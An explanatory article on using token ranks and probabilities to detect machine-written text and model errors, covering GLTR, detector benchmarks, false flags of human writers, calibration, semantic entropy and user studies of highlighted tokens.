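In 2019, most systems used decoding rules that favoured the model's most probable words. Human writers don't favour these words in the same way, so Gehrmann and colleagues expected people to use words far down the ranking more often, even where the model was nearly certain of another word. They found that *New York Times* articles contained more of these words than GPT-2 samples did, at both low and high entropy.

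The hypothesis depends on how systems choose their words, so it may not hold for every generator. A related pattern had already reversed, since Thomas Lavergne and colleagues found the opposite relation between entropy and machine authorship in 2008. Gehrmann and colleagues attributed the change to improvements in language models.

### The corpus test

Gehrmann and colleagues took 50 articles from each of six sources. Three were machines: the largest GPT-2 at a temperature of 0.7, the same model with top-k at 40, and Heliograf, the *Washington Post*'s automatic system for reporting local sport and elections for governor. The human sources were children's books, *New York Times* articles, and abstracts from *Nature* and *Science*.

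The researchers trained simple classifiers on two human and two machine sources, tested them on the remaining pair, and repeated this for every combination. They measured success by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a random machine text gets a more machine-like score than a random human one. Guessing would again score 0.5.

| What the classifier used | GPT-2 as scoring model | BERT as scoring model |
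|---|---|---|
| Distribution of words over GLTR's four colours (rank) | 0.87 ± 0.07 | 0.85 ± 0.09 |
| Average probability | 0.71 ± 0.25 | 0.70 ± 0.27 |

A classifier that used only the words themselves scored 0.63. The human texts used words outside GPT-2's top 100 predictions 2.41 times as often as the machine texts did. For BERT, the figure was 1.67.

These results don't establish that rank is a better signal than probability. The rank classifier used four numbers per article, while the probability classifier used only one, an average that can obscure a handful of very unlikely words. The sources also differed in subject matter as well as authorship. Scientific abstracts contain technical terms that a general model ranks far down whether a person or a machine wrote them, so the model's poor fit to scientific text may account for part of the 2.41.

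### The student study

Gehrmann and colleagues then tested the display on 35 volunteers from a university class on natural language processing. In the first round, each student saw five texts without colours and had 90 seconds to judge which were real. After a brief tutorial on the overlay, the student judged five more texts with the colours on. Each round had two paragraphs from GPT-2 at a temperature of 0.7, one from Heliograf and two from the *New York Times*.

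Accuracy rose from 54.2 per cent without the overlay to 72.3 per cent with it. The increase remained significant after the researchers controlled for whether students were native speakers and how hard they found the task. Without the overlay, students accepted 56 per cent of the texts as real when only 40 per cent were, and they judged Heliograf texts real more often than GPT-2 texts (68.6 against 51.4 per cent). A student who called every text fake would have scored 60 per cent, which is more than the students scored without the overlay but less than they scored with it.

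The researchers randomly assigned texts to the two rounds, so the second set was probably not easier. But every student used the overlay second, after practising on five texts and seeing a tutorial with one human and one machine passage, both coloured. No comparison group did both rounds without colours, so the study cannot separate the effect of the colours from that of practice and teaching. Some clues the students noticed were also visible without colours, such as GPT-2's repeated use of the name Pérez where a person would have written "he".

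The participants were a small group with an unusual interest in language models, and the generators are now seven years old. The study tested only whether students could recognise machine text, not whether they understood what a rank meant or could predict the model's behaviour, so the 72.3 per cent is not evidence that rank colours help people understand a model.

### From colours to a score

Later researchers took the human reader out and reduced the ranks to numbers that a program could compare with a cut-off. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) describes three versions:

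- Rank is the average rank of the tokens in a text.
- Log-rank is the average of the logarithms of those ranks.
- GLTR, as a detector, is the share of tokens within the top 10, 100 and 1,000.

Average rank is the most fragile of the three, because one token can dominate it. Suppose 99 of a text's 100 tokens have rank 1 and the other, a rare name, has rank 40,000. The average rank is about 401. A second text whose tokens all have rank 100 has an average of 100, so it appears more predictable, although it never uses the model's top-ranked token. Average log-rank is 0.11 for the first text and 4.6 for the second, which correctly makes the first appear more predictable. GLTR's colours would also make the difference obvious, because the first text would be green except for one purple word and the second would be entirely yellow.

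These scores are now used mainly as baselines for newer methods. *DetectZoo* (Ebrahimi, Jamali and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit with 36 text detectors and credits four simple ones to the GLTR paper: average rank, log-rank, average log-probability and entropy.

### Rank scores on newer text

Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (*RAID*, 2024) compared 12 detectors on text from 11 models in eight genres, including news, recipes and poetry. They set each detector's cut-off so that it wrongly flagged 5 per cent of human texts, then measured how much machine text it caught. GLTR caught 62.6 per cent, compared with 85.0 per cent for the best detector, a commercial product called Originality. GLTR caught 81.4 per cent of the text from ChatGPT and 53.7 per cent of the text from the newer GPT-4.

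GLTR detected text from chat models more often than text from base models. It identified 75.4 per cent of texts from the chat version of Mistral and 49.1 per cent from the base version, and the MPT and Cohere models showed the same pattern. This fits the earlier finding that chat training concentrates probability on fewer tokens. GLTR may therefore be partly detecting a trait of chat models rather than one common to all machine text.

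Rank-based detection did worse in *DetectRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 detectors in eight languages on text from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max. The benchmark used the F1 score, which penalises both missed machine texts and false alarms and is 100 for a perfect detector. Log-rank scored 67.2 on test data similar to the data used to set its cut-off, and 39.9 with a cut-off meant to flag only 1 per cent of human texts. A program that called every text human would score about 33 if half the texts were human. The best trained classifier averaged 95.6 over the benchmark's eight tests, and 91.3 with the stricter cut-off.

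Average rank remains a poor detector of machine text even with a better scoring model. In *Token-Level Likelihood-Array Regression for Membership Inference and AI-Generated Text Detection*, Sun and Cai (2026) scored 600 human passages and 600 GPT-4o passages with five open models, including three versions of Qwen3. GPT-4o wrote each of its passages by continuing the opening of a human one, and both passages in a pair were the same length, so subject and length did little to distinguish them. Here are the areas under the curve for the five scoring models.

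| Score | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Average rank | 0.61–0.63 |
| Log-rank | 0.64–0.80 |
| Average log-probability | 0.64–0.82 |
| Entropy | 0.53–0.69 |
| Sun and Cai's trained method | 0.985–0.996 |

The method uses probabilities from the same scoring models, but it computes them many times with different amounts of preceding text and learns from labelled examples which patterns matter. The scoring model's output therefore still contains strong evidence of authorship, but reducing it to a single rank for each token discards most of that evidence.

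Machine text is sometimes less predictable than human text. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, used Falcon-7B to score text from eight open models. Overall, average log-probability had an area under the curve of 0.43, and a score that combines probability with log-rank had 0.48, both worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, log-probability gave 0.78, in line with GLTR's hypothesis. For the smaller gpt-oss-20b it gave 0.03, so the human texts were nearly always more predictable. The experiment did not test rank alone, but a reader who associates likely words with machines would have misjudged almost every pair of human and gpt-oss-20b texts.

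### Detection without ranks

The most accurate current detectors do not display ranks. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, gave language models a document and asked who wrote it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, each identified 97 per cent of fully machine-written documents across 24 collections of text. Gemini wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 human documents in English, and Pangram flagged none.

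This ability is recent. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, from 2024, was 55 per cent accurate at judging who wrote the prose, while Claude Fable 5.2 was 94 per cent accurate. Fable 5.2 still did worse on mixed authorship, identifying the prose correctly in 81.2 per cent of documents where a model had written or polished a person's ideas, compared with 96.5 per cent of fully machine-written ones.

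*Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) reports much lower accuracy, averaging 72.8 per cent on text by Claude Opus 4.7. That average includes old models used as detectors, and the oldest generation did barely better than chance. But even the newest generation of detectors did worse on text from the newest generators, so results on text from older models may not hold for the next model.

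Language models can also give reasons and quote passages as evidence, which GLTR's colours cannot do, but these reasons do not always determine the verdict. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text was human-written because it contained a date that predated language models. When Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, at most four of its verdicts on the prose changed, no more than when they reran the same prompt.

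### Predictable human prose

The reason ranks cause false accusations is clearest from the test that would be ideal if one knew all the probabilities. Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, show that the best possible score for a text x is a ratio:

Λ(x) = (probability that the model writes x) / (probability that a person writes x)

Suppose a stock sentence has a probability of one in a million whether the model or a person is writing. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1, so the sentence is no evidence either way, even if every token in it is green. A more unusual sentence might have a probability of 10⁻¹² from the model and 10⁻¹⁴ from people. Its tokens rank further down overall, yet the model is 100 times as likely as people to write it. A rank display gives information only about the model's probability, which is the top half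 of the ratio. Koike and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the same ratio is the best test of whether a model trained on a text, so a memorised human passage can look machine-written too.

Human writing in formulaic genres risks being mistaken for machine text. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reviews research in which detectors were especially likely to flag literature reviews, presumably because of their formal, standardised style. In medical informatics, false positive rates exceeded 8 per cent for some types of journal.

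People writing in a second language are also at risk of being wrongly flagged. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing and Information* (2025) describes a test of seven detectors on essays people wrote for the TOEFL, an English examination for non-native speakers. The detectors wrongly flagged more than half of these essays, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays that all seven flagged had lower perplexity than the rest. After ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, they became more predictable and the detectors flagged more of them. This suggests that simple wording was at least part of the cause, although the detectors may also have been reacting to ChatGPT's edits.

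The problem may be concentrated in short texts, which give any detector less evidence. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company Turnitin said its tool showed a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words. When Tang and colleagues cut texts to 64 tokens, the score that combines probability with log-rank averaged an area under the curve of 0.59, compared with 0.67 at 256 tokens. The paper on autistic writing also reports that people and detectors may mistake autistic styles for AI, but the evidence so far is anecdotal.

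Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 detectors on manuscripts that non-native writers had sent to an editing service. GLTR flagged 99.9 per cent of the manuscripts from 2018 to 2022 as machine-written, though the researchers treat these as human-written. Log-rank flagged all of them, and Binoculars, which compares the predictions of two models, flagged almost none. The researchers converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and used a cut-off of 0.5 throughout, and they warn that the absolute rates depend on this choice. A cut-off fitted to these manuscripts could have brought GLTR's rate down to 5 per cent, but GLTR would then have missed more machine text. The collection has no manuscripts by native authors, so it cannot show that non-native writers are flagged more often than native ones.

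The evidence on editing is more reliable because it compares two versions of the same manuscript. After a professional editor corrected the English, GLTR's score moved slightly towards "machine", by 0.006 for the least edited fifth of documents and 0.019 for the most edited fifth. This is probably because mistakes are improbable tokens, so correcting them makes a text more predictable, which can make the page greener.

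Even a modest error rate produces many false accusations when most writers are honest. Suppose 100 of 1,000 essays are machine-written and a teacher uses GLTR with the rates from *RAID*. It would flag about 63 of the machine essays and 45 of the 900 human ones, so roughly two in five accused students would be innocent. If the honest students wrote predictable prose and the false positive rate rose from 5 to 20 per cent, it would flag 180 of them, and about three in four accused students would be innocent. In 2024, Dugan and colleagues opposed any disciplinary use of detectors. The newest detectors make far fewer errors in tests, but a green page is no stronger as evidence, because its colours still come from ranks.

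## Whether unlikely tokens mark errors

Red marks a token that the scoring model did not expect. The colour doesn't show whether the claim is true or whether the wording is one of several good ones, so a reader may mistake a red word in a factual answer for an error.

In "Paris has about two million souls", a model would probably rank "souls" far below "people" and "inhabitants". A rank display would then highlight the word, although it is only old-fashioned and the figure is right. "Most delegates signed the Declaration of Independence on July 4, 1776" is false, because most of them signed on 2 August. Popular accounts repeat the July date so often that each of its tokens would probably be at rank 1, and the display would colour them as well predicted.

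Unlikely tokens could still be wrong more often than likely ones, depending on the length of the answer and how the model was trained.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, 70 per cent of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.7 should be correct.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them it gives its answer a probability of 0.9, and 45 of those answers (75 per cent) are right. On the other 40 it gives a probability of 0.6, and 24 (60 per cent) are right. The model is calibrated on the second group and overconfident on the first. Researchers usually summarise the gaps as the expected calibration error:

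ECE = [sum of (questions in group / all questions) × |share correct − average probability| over every group]

For this model it is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.09.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why models trained only to predict text tend to be calibrated. If a model gave a probability of 0.7 to answers that were right only 60 per cent of the time, it could predict text better by lowering those probabilities, and long training should produce such an easy improvement. In a multiple-choice test, the answer is a single letter, so the probability of the next token is also the probability of the answer.

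### Multiple choice and chat training

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares the base and chat versions of six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. It calculates calibration error from the models' probabilities for all four answer letters, A to D, not only the chosen one. The results for four of the six models are below.

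| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, chat | ECE, base | ECE, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.245 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.421 |

All six chat versions were more accurate than their base versions but worse calibrated. On average, the training added 0.131 to the calibration error, and putting the question in a chat format added 0.027 more. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives one likely reason. Most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so training a model to score well on them rewards confident guessing.

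Asking the model whether an answer is true does not solve the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did this with the chat models and found that the probability of "true" was on average 16 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own reply than when the same answer appeared in the user's message.

Overconfident probabilities can still separate right answers from wrong ones. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, imagine a model that assigns a probability of 0.9 to every right answer and 0.8 to every wrong one. Such a model is badly calibrated, but anyone who knows the pattern can identify every mistake.

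One study tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets. It measured the area under the curve, which here is the chance that a right answer has a higher probability than a wrong one. GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate model, reached 0.855, while Falcon 7B, the least accurate, reached 0.518, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The probabilities of more accurate models were generally better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but they were no better calibrated. Twenty questions with known answers were enough to set a useful probability cut-off. When models declined to answer below it, their scores improved substantially under a rule that penalised wrong answers.

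A rank display would show none of this, because Plaut and colleagues used greedy decoding, which puts every letter, right or wrong, at rank 1.

Single-token answers have uses beyond tests. In *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, Thelwall and Yang (2025) had ChatGPT 4o-mini rate 96,800 journal articles from 1 to 4, then averaged the possible ratings for each article, weighted by their token probabilities. If "3" had a probability of 0.6 and "4" had 0.4, the article would get 3.4. These averages correlated slightly better with experts' scores for the department that submitted the article than the plain ratings did. Departmental scores were the closest available measure because the experts' scores for individual articles no longer exist.

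### The probability of a word and the odds of an event

Even a single token's probability may differ from the probability of what it describes. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable*, gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek ten scenarios with known odds, such as flipping a coin, rolling a die and drawing a card. They ran each prompt five times unchanged and five times with an added instruction such as "fair" or "uniformly at random".

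Every answer was a possible outcome, but the models' probabilities were far from the true ones. Asked to flip a coin, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek both answered "heads" all ten times, with a probability of almost 1 instead of 0.5. Asked to roll a die, GPT-4.1 always answered "4". It gave "4" a probability of 0.96, which fell only to 0.92 when the prompt specified a fair die. The true probability is 0.17. Asked to draw a card uniformly at random, DeepSeek picked the seven of hearts every time. In separate chats, both models could state the correct odds.

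Five runs per prompt is a small sample, but a probability near 1 for "heads" is far from the 0.5 of a fair coin. That probability describes how the model answers the prompt, and it would be a mistake to read it as a forecast. A model that simulated a die properly would give each face a probability of about 0.17, and LLM-FACETS, the probability display for auditors, would colour any roll red even though nothing was wrong with it.

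### One wrong token early in an answer

In longer answers, a mistake can make the text after it look right. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that sometimes correctly names the target of the cancer drug sotorasib as KRAS G12C, and sometimes names it as KRAS G12D.

Suppose the model has written "The target is KRAS G12" and gives "C" a probability of 0.6 and "D" 0.3. Sampling picks "D", which is wrong. The model predicts each later token from text that includes this mistake, so it might continue with "a mutation common in pancreatic cancer". That phrase is true of G12D and very likely to follow it, but it does not describe the drug's actual target. If the next ten tokens have a probability of 0.95 each, the average over all eleven is 0.89. GLTR would colour the whole passage green,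 since "D" ranked second. A probability display would highlight only the "D" and show the rest of the false statement as likely.

The actress example in Bigelow and colleagues' study went wrong in the same way after the single token "Mia". In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) also noticed that the tokens after the first in an answer often had high probabilities whether the answer was right or wrong, so they measured certainty from the first token alone.

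A mistake can also begin after the first token. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined wrong answers from models that had given the right answer a substantial probability. In about 80 per cent of these cases, the model's first token matched the start of the right answer and the text went wrong later. In the other 20 per cent, the first token was already wrong, and competition between spellings, like the competition between synonyms described earlier, seems to have contributed. The most likely spelling of the right answer had a probability of 0.26, about a third of the figure for comparable correct answers.

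### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues developed semantic entropy to separate doubt about wording from doubt about meaning. It compares whole answers instead of tokens, in four steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with sampling. They used ten answers at temperature 1.
2. Group the answers that mean the same. A language model checks each pair, and two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question.
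3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescale the totals to sum to one. If the interface does not return probabilities, use each group's share of the answers instead.
4. Calculate the entropy of the groups:

SE = −[sum of p(c) × ln p(c) over every meaning c]

Suppose ten answers to "What is the capital of France?" are "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times, "France's capital Paris" twice and "Lyon" once. Treating these as four different answers gives an entropy of 1.28, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four answers. Grouping them by meaning gives Paris a probability of 0.9 and Lyon 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33. If the sotorasib question produced five answers of each kind, the entropy would stay at 0.69 after grouping.

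The version that counts answers did about as well as the one that uses probabilities. It needs only the text of the answers, so it also works with the many new models that do not return log-probabilities.

Semantic entropy distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an average area under the curve of 0.790 across 30 combinations of model and question set, with answers about a sentence long. The average was 0.691 for ordinary entropy over the same samples and 0.698 for asking the model to judge its own answer. The models were chat versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, which are now old.

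For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues had a program split 21 biographies by GPT-4 into 150 factual claims and write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. Scores based on these answers identified false claims better than asking the model directly whether each claim was true. A display built on this method could colour the whole claims that a reader wants to check.

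The grouping step can go wrong. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The method treated these as different meanings and reported doubt where there was none. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post by the Oxford group behind the method, describes the opposite error, in which the system grouped "brain" with "central nervous system" although the question was which of the two encephalitis inflames. The post estimates that the method takes roughly ten times the computation of a single answer.

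Nakkiran and colleagues used the same grouping idea to test calibration on longer answers. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and compared the largest group's share of the answers with how often that group was right. In more than 650 experiments on mathematics and general knowledge, base models were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Many chat models were poorly calibrated, and these were typically overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, calibration was still fairly good after supervised fine-tuning but got worse after preference training.

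Reasoning before answering also worsened the calibration of base models on mathematics, but by making them underconfident. On school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right, yet it made up only a modest share of the samples. This fits the explanation that calibration requires a model to predict, before it writes anything, how likely it is to reach each answer. On a hard problem, it cannot do that until it has worked through the steps.

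### Errors made with high certainty

Token probabilities and semantic entropy can flag a wrong answer only when the model is uncertain about it. Simhi and colleagues looked for confident wrong answers to questions the model could answer correctly. They tested base and chat versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and ran some further tests on Gemma 2 27B.

The researchers first kept the questions that a model answered correctly in one greedy attempt and five sampled ones. They then asked the same questions within different prompts. One was written as if by a child asking for help with a school project, and another described two students, Alice and Bob, taking a test. They collected the answers that became wrong and measured the model's certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the second choice, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they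 set the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

Between 10 and 40 per cent of the wrong answers were above the cut-off for certainty. Chat versions tended to give their wrong answers higher probabilities. On trivia questions in the child's setting, about a fifth of the errors had a probability of at least 0.5 in the base version of Mistral and at least 0.9 in the chat version. When asked what concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off, the chat version of Llama answered "hydrogen gas" with a probability of 0.98. The correct answer is hydrogen chloride.

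These errors recurred across prompts too often to be random slips. Of the trivia questions where the chat version of Mistral gave a wrong answer a high probability under either prompt, 36 per cent came up under both, compared with 8 per cent for randomly chosen errors. But these errors were a small part of all the answers. In the child's setting, base Mistral gave 691 wrong answers and 18,916 right ones to trivia questions, so a fifth of its errors is about 140 answers.

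Some of the answers counted as errors may be correct. The datasets have a fixed reference answer for each question, and two of the six examples that Simhi and colleagues print look correct. One model answered "species richness" when asked for the measure of the number of species in an area, where the reference answer was "biodiversity". Another named Molly Parker as the mother in *Lost in Space*, a part she played in the 2018 series, but the reference answer was the actress from the 1960s. The researchers had already removed synonyms and near-matches, so the true rates are probably only somewhat lower than the published ones.

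A follow-up paper, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), put the share of such errors made with high certainty at 9 to 43 per cent. It also tested whether the models had the knowledge they failed to use. Adjusting a model's internal signals during generation corrected up to 22 per cent of the errors on questions it could otherwise answer, but fewer than 8 per cent of the errors on questions it could not.

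Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeats every time. For each question, they generated one greedy answer and 15 sampled ones, and called an error consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. They then measured how well several methods separated right answers from consistent and inconsistent errors, using four chat models and two sets of questions. The table gives the range of areas under the curve.

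| Method | Errors that varied | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Trained detector using a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy fails to detect consistent errors almost by definition, because 16 answers with the same meaning have an entropy of zero. Token probability could in principle detect them, but it was often little better than guessing. Larger models made fewer errors that varied between answers but about as many consistent ones, so consistent errors are likely to make up a growing share of the remaining mistakes.

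The detector in the last row does better because different models tend to make different consistent errors. When Qwen2.5 14B consistently made an error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6 per cent of the time. The detector needs internal signals from both models, which makers of commercial models do not provide. But the finding suggests that a second model's answer is more useful than another sample from the first.

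### The case for token signals

Token probabilities take almost no extra computation to obtain, and on short answers they can predict correctness better than semantic entropy. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, tested five open models on trivia and science questions. The total log-probability of a model's most likely answer was the better predictor in all ten combinations of model and question set. With Gemma 7B on trivia, for example, the area under the curve was 0.812 for log-probability and 0.690 for semantic entropy.

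This seems to contradict the results of Farquhar and colleagues, but the comparisons differ. Farquhar and colleagues used full-sentence answers, which can be reworded in more ways. Nguyen and colleagues also generated the answers for semantic entropy with a method designed to produce varied answers, which may have exaggerated the model's uncertainty.

Averaging the token signals over a whole answer can hide one doubtful token, as it did with "D" in the sotorasib example. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) combine the average and highest entropy of an answer's tokens into one score. On eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, this score detected errors better than any other method that uses a single answer and only the model's output probabilities.

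When a name, number or date has a low probability, a reader can check the list of alternatives to see whether they are different spellings or different facts. "St" and "Saint" are two spellings of the same word, so a low probability there is no cause for concern. But if a sentence about a drug has "C" and "D" as the alternatives after "KRAS G12", they name different mutations, and the reader has reason to look up which one the drug targets.

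*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) recommends using both token probabilities and disagreement between sampled answers, because they fail in different cases. Token probabilities sometimes show uncertainty when every sampled answer agrees, and disagreement can reveal an error made up of likely tokens. Neither would detect a false date that a model repeats every time with a probability near 1.

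## What users do when tokens are highlighted

Highlighting unlikely tokens is usually meant to get people to check them. Four experiments published between 2023 and 2026 tested whether this works. In one, accuracy on a hard question doubled, but the other three found no significant change in accuracy.

All four experiments used probability displays, so their results do not transfer directly to ranks. One of them, for example, coloured numbers red at a probability of 0.5 or less. A number at 0.45 ranks second at worst, so GLTR would colour it green and the reader would get no warning. GLTR's student study did show ranks, but it tested whether people could recognise machine-written text rather than catch a model's mistakes. How people respond to a coloured word and what they conclude about uncoloured words probably do carry over to ranks.

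### A red number as a reason to ask again

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, first ran a test without colours, asking 90 people to choose between pairs of SUVs by the ratio of cargo space to length. Some used an ordinary search engine and others a search tool built on GPT-3.5. On routine pairs, both groups were right more than nine times in ten. For one car in the last pair, the model often gave the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. Accuracy on that pair was 93 per cent with the search engine and 47 per cent with the model. Nobody who received the wrong figure asked for it again, although it was very small for such a large car. The two groups rated their tools as about equally reliable.

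The second experiment had 120 participants and used GPT-3, because GPT-3.5 did not return token probabilities. The tool coloured only the measurements in its answers, red if the probability was 0.5 or less and green if it was higher. It based each colour on a single token, such as "47" in "47.2". One group saw both colours, another saw only the red, and a third saw plain text.

The groups did about equally well on two routine pairs. On the hard pair, accuracy was 26 per cent without colours, 58 per cent with red and green, and 53 per cent with red only. Most of the improvement came from people asking follow-up questions. In the group without colours, 19 people asked for the whole comparison in their first query on both the second and the third pair, and only two followed up each time. In the coloured groups, 5 of the 24 people who began this way followed up on the routine pair, and 15 of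 31 did so on the hard one.

About half of those people therefore accepted the first answer despite the red highlighting. With two cars to choose from, guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time, and the groups that saw coloured text did little better than that on the hard pair.

The setup of the task also made the colours more useful. The researchers put the correct measurements into a hidden prompt for every query except the first one on the hard pair. That first answer often contained a mistake to which the model had given a low probability, so red was a good sign of an error. The model had the correct measurements for any later query, so asking again reliably fixed the mistake. Red is not a good sign of the confident, consistent errors described in the previous section, and asking again does not reliably fix them.

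### Harmless tokens in code

Computer code is a harder case when a display can highlight any token, not only those that state a fact. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), 30 programmers each corrected flawed solutions to three short Python problems, which OpenAI's Codex had written in June 2022. They corrected one solution without highlights, one with highlights on tokens with a probability below 0.694, and one with highlights on tokens that programmers were likely to edit. The researchers randomised which problem came with which display.

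The low-probability display highlighted many harmless tokens. In a solution that converted numbers to base 7, it highlighted "class", "if", "else" and "return", which were all correct. The one mistake that made the solution fail its tests was an extra "0". In the second, it highlighted the "def" that begins a function but not the wrong function name or the word "end", which does not belong in Python. In the third, it highlighted one of the two real errors, but also a comment that read "# Solution:" and a correct list. It often highlighted new variable names and comparison signs such as "<=" too.

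Many of these tokens are at open positions, such as the name of a new variable. Those with a probability above 0.5 were the model's first choice, so a rank display would have shown them as well predicted. The researchers chose 0.694 only because it made the two displays highlight about the same number of characters.

| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, in minutes | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
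| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of highlights, from 1 to 7 | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

The low-probability highlights gave no benefit over plain code. Programmers were significantly faster with the edit-based highlights than with the low-probability ones, but the advantage over plain code fell just short of significance. The differences in tests passed were not significant. A ten-minute limit makes the results harder to interpret, because 70 per cent of participants reached it with plain code or low-probability highlights, compared with 44 per cent with edit-based highlights. The gap in time might have been wider without the limit.

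The edit-based display, however, relied on something close to an answer key, which no tool has for code it has just written. To build it, the researchers had nine other programmers correct the same solutions, with six working on each problem, and highlighted the tokens that at least four of the six had changed. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the makers of coding assistants could train a general version on records of users' edits. It would still miss mistakes that programmers tend to overlook and therefore leave unedited.

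Highlighting led programmers to keep far fewer of the likely-edit tokens but only slightly fewer of the low-probability ones. They kept 53.5 per cent of the likely-edit tokens in plain code and 35.3 per cent of the same tokens when they were highlighted. For the low-probability tokens, the figures were 76.8 and 73.9 per cent, so people did not simply change whatever was coloured. One participant dismissed the low-probability highlights as noise and ignored them.

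### Translation editing

Translators who correct machine output have the original text beside them, so they can check every highlight. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, had 24 professionals edit translations of medical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian or Dutch. The drafts came from NLLB, an open translation model. A quarter of the translators worked without highlights. The others saw highlights from one of three sources:

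- the translation model's own uncertainty
- a separate model trained to find translation errors
- the changes that at least two of three earlier translators had made to the same text

The uncertainty measure shows how much a token's log-probability varies over ten runs, each with random parts of the network switched off. It is related to a probability display but differs from it.

None of the highlights made translators consistently faster, not even those based on earlier translators' changes. Translators into Italian changed more than twice as much text with highlights as without, while translators into Dutch changed about a third less.

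In the Italian group, translators who saw uncertainty highlights changed 25 per cent of the highlighted characters. Those who worked without highlights changed 11 per cent of the same characters, so the colour seems to have prompted some extra edits. The Dutch figures were 20 per cent with highlights and 22 per cent without, which shows no such effect. Only three translators worked in each combination of language and display, so personal habits could explain much of the difference.

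Highlights helped most clearly with 13 serious errors that the researchers had planted, such as negated statements and altered numbers. Translators with highlights corrected 16 to 20 per cent more of these errors than translators without. The uncertainty highlights covered all 13 in both languages, but this was an easy test because the model had not generated the errors. It may assign much higher probabilities to its own mistakes.

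Most of the translators said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. Several found the highlights distracting because so many marked words were correct.

### Less reliance on all advice

People can also respond to highlights by trusting the whole text less. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) asked 400 people to answer two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and to estimate how many beans were in two jars. After each answer, participants saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice on the logic questions was wrong about half the time.

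One group saw plain advice, a second saw advice with highlighted tokens, a third saw advice with a sentence reminding them to verify the information, and a fourth saw advice that left out the final answer. The highlights were strong red for log-probabilities below −1 (a probability of about 0.37) and pink for those between −1 and −0.5 (about 0.61). The researchers extended the colours to whole words and removed them from articles. Participants knew that the colours meant uncertainty, but not how the researchers had measured it.

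Bo and colleagues measured reliance only in cases where a participant's first answer differed from the advice. The results for the logic questions follow.

| | Plain advice | Highlights | Reminder | No final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed good advice | 66% | 52% | 71% | 58% |
| Rejected bad advice | 44% | 62% | 56% | 63% |
| Appropriate reliance ratio | 1.17 | 1.35 | 1.62 | 1.54 |

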